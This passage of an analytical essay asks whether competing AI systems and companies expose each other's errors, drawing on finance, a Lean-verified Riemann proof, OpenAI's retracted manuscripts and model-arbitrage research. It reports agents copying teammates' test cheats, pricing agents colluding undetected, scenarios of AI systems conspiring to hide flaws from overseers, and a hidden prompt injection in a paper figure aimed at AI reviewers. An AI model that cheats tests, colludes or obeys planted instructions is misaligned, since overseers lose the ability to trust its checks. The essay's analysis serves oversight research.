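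Claude Opus 5.5 did not join in. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to others.

These agents were teammates, so none of them could win customers by exposing another's cheat, as a rival company might. Competition could therefore lead to more reports of cheating. It could also lead to more copying, because a company might lose sales to a rival whose product passes more tests. The experiments don't measure either effect, but they show that an error can spread among agents without any promise of profit, so removing the profit may not be enough to stop it.

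### Whether AI systems would conspire

In all of these cases, the traders and agents went along with an error without needing to make a deal. It would be worse if several AI systems colluded deliberately, agreeing openly or tacitly to hide something from the people who rely on them to check one another.

Eric Drexler argues that people can make such agreements very hard to reach. One system can propose a plan, others can look for flaws in it, and still others can compare the results. Operators can train the systems differently, give them different information, restrict what they can say to each other and clear their memories between tasks. A system that tries to collude then can't be sure which others will join, and any system it approaches may report it.

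The arithmetic supports Drexler's view if each system decides independently. If a plot needs ten systems and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. With thirty systems, it is about 4 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect this protection to fail once AI systems become much more capable than people. Yudkowsky imagines one system designing a machine and another, with different aims, checking the design. The designer could hide something in the plans that the checker would recognise but people would not, and that would later give both systems power. The checker would gain more by approving the design than by reporting the hidden feature.

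Yudkowsky also thinks that very capable systems could predict one another's choices by reasoning about one another's programs. They could then rely on a bargain without exchanging messages. People could not join the bargain because they can't verify such promises. If the systems reason in similar ways, their decisions are not independent, so ten systems that follow the same argument might all go along with the bargain nine times out of ten.

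The two sides assume different things about what the systems want. Drexler assumes that developers can build highly capable systems that do limited tasks and have no ambitions beyond them. A share of future power would not tempt such a system, so even a small reward for honest checking could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that very capable systems will develop their own aims that reach far beyond the task. Those systems could gain more from a successful plot than an overseer could offer them for exposing it.

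They also differ over how much control people will have. Drexler's arrangement needs operators who keep the systems separate and can recognise a true report of collusion. Commercial pressure works against that separation, since customers often want agents that remember past work and communicate freely. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs systems that can recognise a hidden offer and be confident that the other side will honour it. Neither set of conditions is certain to hold, and if Drexler's failed, that would not by itself show that Yudkowsky and Soares's were met.

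Experiments give each side some support. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. This suggests that restricting communication helps, as Drexler expects. But reading the models' written reasoning did not reliably detect collusion. In one study, the model whose explanations were most faithful to its reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

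These pricing agents only had to discover that high prices are profitable. They did not have to recognise a secret offer, verify a promise or deceive an overseer looking for collusion, so their success is weak evidence about whether more capable systems could do those things.

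## Where the comparison with markets fails and correction works

A company can profit from going along with an error only until somebody proves the error to the people who pay. Traders often cannot do that. In 1998 anyone could show that Royal Dutch and Shell split their income 60 to 40, but this did not help LTCM, because its profit depended on what other investors would pay for the shares. When a checker quotes the sixty-day rule from the law, anyone who reads the rule can see that the market leader is wrong, and the checker has no money at stake if people take a year to read it.

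Better models and better tests also make an AI system's mistakes easier to find, whereas no amount of research would have lowered the fee for borrowing Palm shares in 2000. Both advantages are greatest for verifiable tasks, whose answers a machine can check, such as formal proofs and code with sound tests.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, in a language called Lean that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds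 for this:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

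The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, with help from Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. The result didn't depend on Claude's judgment, because the proof was checked by Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, and by nanoda, a second kernel that other people had written independently. A blind spot common to all Claude models would not have affected the kernels. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. He also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

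Proof checkers are also hard to trick. The Lean community ran its checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them. AI reviewers are easier to manipulate. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with a hidden message telling AI reviewers to ignore their earlier instructions and review the paper favourably. The message was in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

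People accepted the proof before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Rubinstein used three competing AI products, Claude, Codex and Gemini, to help write the guide, but no rival's AI had to confirm the proof.

The proof checkers could settle everything except whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had to judge that, and had done so before the proof appeared. Few other claims come with an agreed formal statement. A computer could check a program that counts sixty days from a given date, but someone would still have to decide whether the legal period starts on a worker's last day or on the day of the last payment.

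The proof was also correct, so there was no error to fix. The case is evidence that a mechanical check can win people's trust within a day, and the same checks would presumably have exposed a gap in the proof just as fast.

### Who finds the errors

A case with real errors occurred six weeks earlier, on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Alex Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes.

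OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI attached an explanation to each and revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof and in one only to update a citation. A complete formalization of the faulty argument in Lean would not have compiled.

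The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this figure covers only the problems found almost immediately, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably emerge.

The published accounts do not identify who found the sign error. It could have been someone at OpenAI, an outside mathematician or an AI model. The case is therefore evidence that a company can correct itself quickly when a mistake is easy to demonstrate, but not that competitors would make it do so.

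An episode from October 2025 shows more clearly what rivals do. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

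Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. Both were leaders at rival companies, glad to publicise the error and with nothing to lose by doing so, but a mathematician who knew the list made the correction. HAWK is a better example of an AI system finding somebody else's error, though HAWK's designers were not competing with Anthropic to sell AI.

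Relying on outside mathematicians has its own risk, because they can stop helping. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* that a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their field from AI issued a statement on the day of OpenAI's withdrawals. In it, the group said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted the statement.

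### Buying answers and selling them for more

One form of literal arbitrage among AI systems is profitable. In *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets*, Olmedo, Schölkopf and Hardt (2026) consider customers who will pay up to a certain amount for a verifiable solution to a problem. Several companies sell access to models that differ in price and ability. An arbitrageur with no model of its own decides how much to spend on each company's model and sells the solutions for less than they would otherwise cost.

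In an invented example, a cheap model costs $0.20 per attempt and solves half of all problems. A strong model costs $1.00 per attempt and solves 80 per cent, including every problem the cheap one can solve. The arbitrageur tries the cheap model first, tests the result, and pays for the strong model only if the result fails.

| | Strong model only | Cheap model first |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per problem | $1.00 | $0.70 |
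| Problems solved | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per solved problem | $1.25 | $0.88 |

If the arbitrageur charges $1.20 for each solved problem, it undercuts the strong model and keeps about 27 per cent of its revenue as profit.

Olmedo and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2 on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. Simple strategies earned net profit margins of up to 40 per cent, and strategies designed to work across different kinds of problem were also profitable. When several arbitrageurs competed, customers paid less and the model companies earned less from each additional sale. But arbitrageurs brought smaller model companies revenue earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

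All of this depends on having a test. In the invented example, the arbitrageur has to know at once which half of the cheap model's answers to throw away. If its test wrongly passed one in five of the cheap model's failures, a tenth of all customers would receive broken code. Without a test, the arbitrageur would have to pay for the strong model every time or sell many wrong answers, and customers would have no reason to trust it over the companies it buys from.

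A quick test also removes most of the obstacles that real arbitrageurs face. The result arrives in minutes, so the AI system acting as arbitrageur doesn't need patient investors. It risks only a few attempts, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone that a rival is wrong.

But the trade that Olmedo and colleagues studied corrects the price of answers and can leave the errors uncorrected. The arbitrageur discards a faulty answer without telling the company that sold it or anyone else who received it. A similar service could ask all five pension assistants about the deadline, look up the law, and sell the answer "sixty". Its customers would have the right answer, but the market leader would still tell everyone else "ninety".

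### Doubts that nobody adds up

A share price can combine many investors' small doubts about a company. AI systems have no equivalent way to combine weak signs of an error, and this matters most when no single checker can prove the error.

Suppose the odds are eight to one that some medical claim is right. Each of five checkers has a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is wrong. A checker that considers only its own evidence still thinks, at four to one, that the claim is right, and sees little reason to object. Taken together, the five pieces of evidence make it four to one that the claim is wrong. If the claim were a share, each of the five might sell a little, and the falling price would tell the others that somebody else had doubts too. Without a price, the assistant's users see one confident sentence. (The checkers could pool their evidence directly,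 but competitors seldom do.)

Research proposals are a good test of this kind of judgment, because nobody can be sure which is better until someone has done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to give scores from 1 to 5 to experiment proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussion, and 68 per cent of the time afterwards on the judgments they felt strongly about.

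The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77 per cent of these pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best is hard to distinguish from guessing. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50 per cent, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

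Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

The test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. This limitation probably doesn't explain scores this close to chance, but it would matter more if models caught up, because researchers could not easily tell whether a model that disagreed with them had better judgment or worse.

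A panel could compensate for weak judges if their errors were independent. Three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be right 65 per cent of the time by majority vote, and thirteen would be right 77 per cent of the time, the same as a researcher. But if their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

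AI agents that choose their own experiments have similar difficulties. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank small experiments. A separate program then attempted all 415. The agents' first choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. Three AI models decided which experiments were valuable, so the result also depends on their judgment.

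AI systems do much better research when they can measure their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already score. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. This study and TASTE were both about AI safety, so the difference in results probably has more to do with whether a score was available than with the models' knowledge of the field.

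### Funds whose investors could not leave quickly

One reply in finance to the theory of limits to arbitrage is that a fund that knows its investors may leave at the worst moment can try to stop them in advance.

Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, added this possibility to Shleifer and Vishny's model. They let each fund choose at the start how strongly its investors will react to a loss. A fund can impose a lock-up or accept only loyal clients, but must then charge lower fees. Funds that expect the worst mispricing gain most from this protection, so they choose more of it.

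The model predicts that protected funds will recover better after a bad year and that protection will make no difference after a good one. Hombert and Thesmar tested this on 4,426 yearly hedge fund records from 1994 to 2007. Most of the funds had little protection. Only 22 per cent of the records came from funds with a lock-up, usually of about a year, and investors could withdraw the average dollar within three months.

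A bad year here means a return below that of safe government debt. The table compares funds by how long investors had to wait to withdraw their money, including the notice period.

| After a bad year | Wait under three months | Wait of three months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Money withdrawn, as a share of the fund | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Effect on the next year's return | −3.9 points | +1.4 points |

The gap in recovery is therefore 5.3 percentage points, or 4.0 after adjusting for the funds' strategies. After years with returns above 20 per cent, protected and unprotected funds did not differ significantly, as the model predicts. A second database gave similar results.

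During a crisis in 2005, funds that traded convertible bonds (bonds that owners can exchange for shares) lost money, and investors pulled out. They withdrew mainly from funds with weak restrictions on withdrawals, while funds with stronger restrictions took in more money than investors withdrew.

These results don't establish that slower withdrawals cause a better recovery. Funds choose their own terms, and in Hombert and Thesmar's model the protected funds recover more strongly partly because they started in markets with larger errors. The evidence is weaker for lock-ups, whose estimated benefit falls from 4.6 to 2.5 points with the adjustment for strategy and is then no longer statistically clear. When Hombert and Thesmar looked at monthly returns instead of yearly ones, most of the benefit disappeared or reversed, possibly because some funds report smoothed values for assets that rarely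 trade.

The finance researchers Linnainmaa and Moreira also note that funds with lock-ups do considerably better than those without, which raises the same question of whether the lock-ups are the cause. The drop in withdrawals is still easy to believe, because lock-ups are designed to restrict withdrawals. The forced selling in Shleifer and Vishny's model therefore depends partly on which contracts funds choose.

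In an earlier version of the model, however, Hombert and Thesmar predict that stable funding helps a fund less when many other funds have it too (*Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*). When more funds have stable funding, prices fall less in a crisis, so there is less to gain from the recovery. Everyone else benefits from the smaller pricing error, including people who didn't pay for the stable funding, which is the free-rider problem again.

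### Remedies and what they cost

No source offers a tested plan for making AI companies correct one another. The failures in markets and experiments suggest four remedies, each for a different obstacle.

Committed funding would help a checker that loses clients because it disagrees with its rivals, but it would only slow the loop and wouldn't undo the spread of the error. Suppose half of Alder's 100 clients had signed two-year contracts. If a fifth of the others left, Alder would still have 90 clients and could afford 1,800 tests a month, compared with 1,600 without the contracts. But with three mistaken rivals to refute, it could run only 600 tests on each. Even if no client could leave, it could run only 667 on each, down from 2,000 when it had one rival to refute.

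The best evidence for locking clients in is Hombert and Thesmar's finding on withdrawals. The main drawback, which Shleifer and Vishny also saw in lock-ups, is that clients can't leave a bad checker either. A contract could reduce this problem by letting clients leave if the checker did badly on questions with known answers, but not merely because it disagreed with its competitors. The contract should also last long enough for the truth to come out, which might take decades for some medical or policy advice.

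Stable funding does not reduce shared errors. To address those, whoever chooses the checkers has to measure how often all of them are wrong together, because that rate can't be determined from brand names or from comparisons between pairs.

Measuring that rate takes many trusted answers. To be 95 per cent confident that all the checkers fail together on fewer than one question in 100, a buyer would need to test them on about 300 randomly chosen questions and find at least one checker right on each. If they all failed on one question, the buyer would need about 470 questions in total. If experts charged $50 to settle each question, the test would cost between $15,000 and $23,500. The buyer would have to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them, and repeat the test whenever a checker switched to a new model. The result would apply only to questions like the ones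 in the test, and experts who shared the checkers' mistake would not notice it.

Rewards for proven errors address free-riding. They also make exposing an error more attractive than going along with it, as long as the reward exceeds what the company would gain by keeping quiet. But as the curl project found, bounties attract false claims, and somebody has to sort them from the true ones.

A deposit that claimants lose if they are wrong can deter false claims. With a bounty of $5,000 and a deposit of $500, someone whose report has a 5 per cent chance of being right can expect to win $250 and lose $475, and would do better not to send it. Someone with a 30 per cent chance can expect to win $1,500 and lose $350. But a deposit brings back a weakness of markets that AI checkers had mostly escaped, because checkers would again have to risk money on being right, and a small one with a good case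 might be unable to afford it. AI judges could sort the claims more cheaply, though claimants could then try to sway them with hidden instructions like the one in the scientific paper.

Finally, a proven error has to reach someone who is obliged to act on it. OpenAI responded quickly to the sign error, but it did so voluntarily. According to 金融界, a spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. Another company could adopt a different policy.

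A duty to respond could require the company to fix the error or explain publicly, by a set date, why it disagrees. If the company agreed that it had made an error, it would also have to tell the users who had received the wrong answer, because only the company can reach them. A public reply would also help with the waiting problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because every rival and client would know that the others had seen it.

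There is no direct evidence on how AI companies would behave under such a duty. The main burden is likely to be staff time. curl's overworked maintainers could stop accepting reports for a month, but a company with a legal duty to answer would not have that option, and its rivals might flood it with complaints to slow it down.

The duty would be more manageable if it covered only errors that come with a demonstration anyone can repeat. For the pension deadline, the demonstration could consist of the text of the law and a list of prompts that reliably produce the wrong answer. The company could confirm the error in minutes. An objection to a rival's safety research would usually not be covered, because the person raising it could seldom offer more than a judgment.
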